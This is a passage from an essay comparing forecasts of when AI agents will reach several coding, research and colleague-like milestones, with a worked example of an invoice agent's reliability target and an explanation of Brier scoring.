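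If a year means 2,000 working hours, going from 1.5 hours to a year takes 10.4 doublings. At four months each, those would take until about late 2029. His date of mid-2028 therefore depends on faster doubling or on evidence other than the trend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In August they added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they now prefer these to estimates based on time horizons.

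Their November forecast concerns a later milestone, an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. He and his colleagues now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates a lot.

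Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that working agents would take about a decade. He meant agents that someone could employ much like a colleague or an intern, which would need to use a computer well and keep learning on the job.

| Forecaster | What counts as success | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
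| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would give up its human software engineers before its coding AI | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human ones without AI | 2027 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | An agent can be employed like a colleague or an intern | About 2035 |

These forecasts disagree less than their dates make it seem, because they predict different achievements. An agent could complete 80% of eight-hour software tasks in 2028 and still be years from becoming a dependable colleague. A company might also prefer AI researchers that often fail, if they were fast and cheap enough and their failures did little harm. The institute's own panel separated success on software tasks from broader ability. It gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they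 do. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform about nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

The invoice agent's target is four nines, or 99.99% success, so its failure rate must be 0.01%. At 80% success, the failure rate is 20%. A forecaster who used the survey's 2028 or 2030 as the date for unsupervised payments would ignore this 2,000-fold difference.

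### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The invoice forecaster gave a 9% chance that the company would demonstrate the target by the end of 2028. If the company does not, her score is 0.09², or about 0.01. If it does, her score is 0.91², or about 0.83. A rival who said 40% would score 0.16 if the company does not and 0.36 if it does.

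Nobody can observe the agent's true error rate, so nobody can score her 24% chance that the agent will have *reached* the target by then. She should therefore publish forecasts of outcomes that people can count. Under her original weights, there was a 34% chance of 12 or fewer errors in the 20,000 invoices a year later, and anyone can check that error count by early 2028.

One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true probability of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. It would take about 230 independent questions like this to have a 50% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, which forecaster was better. Questions about the same invoice agent would not be independent, and neither were Christiano's dozen bets.
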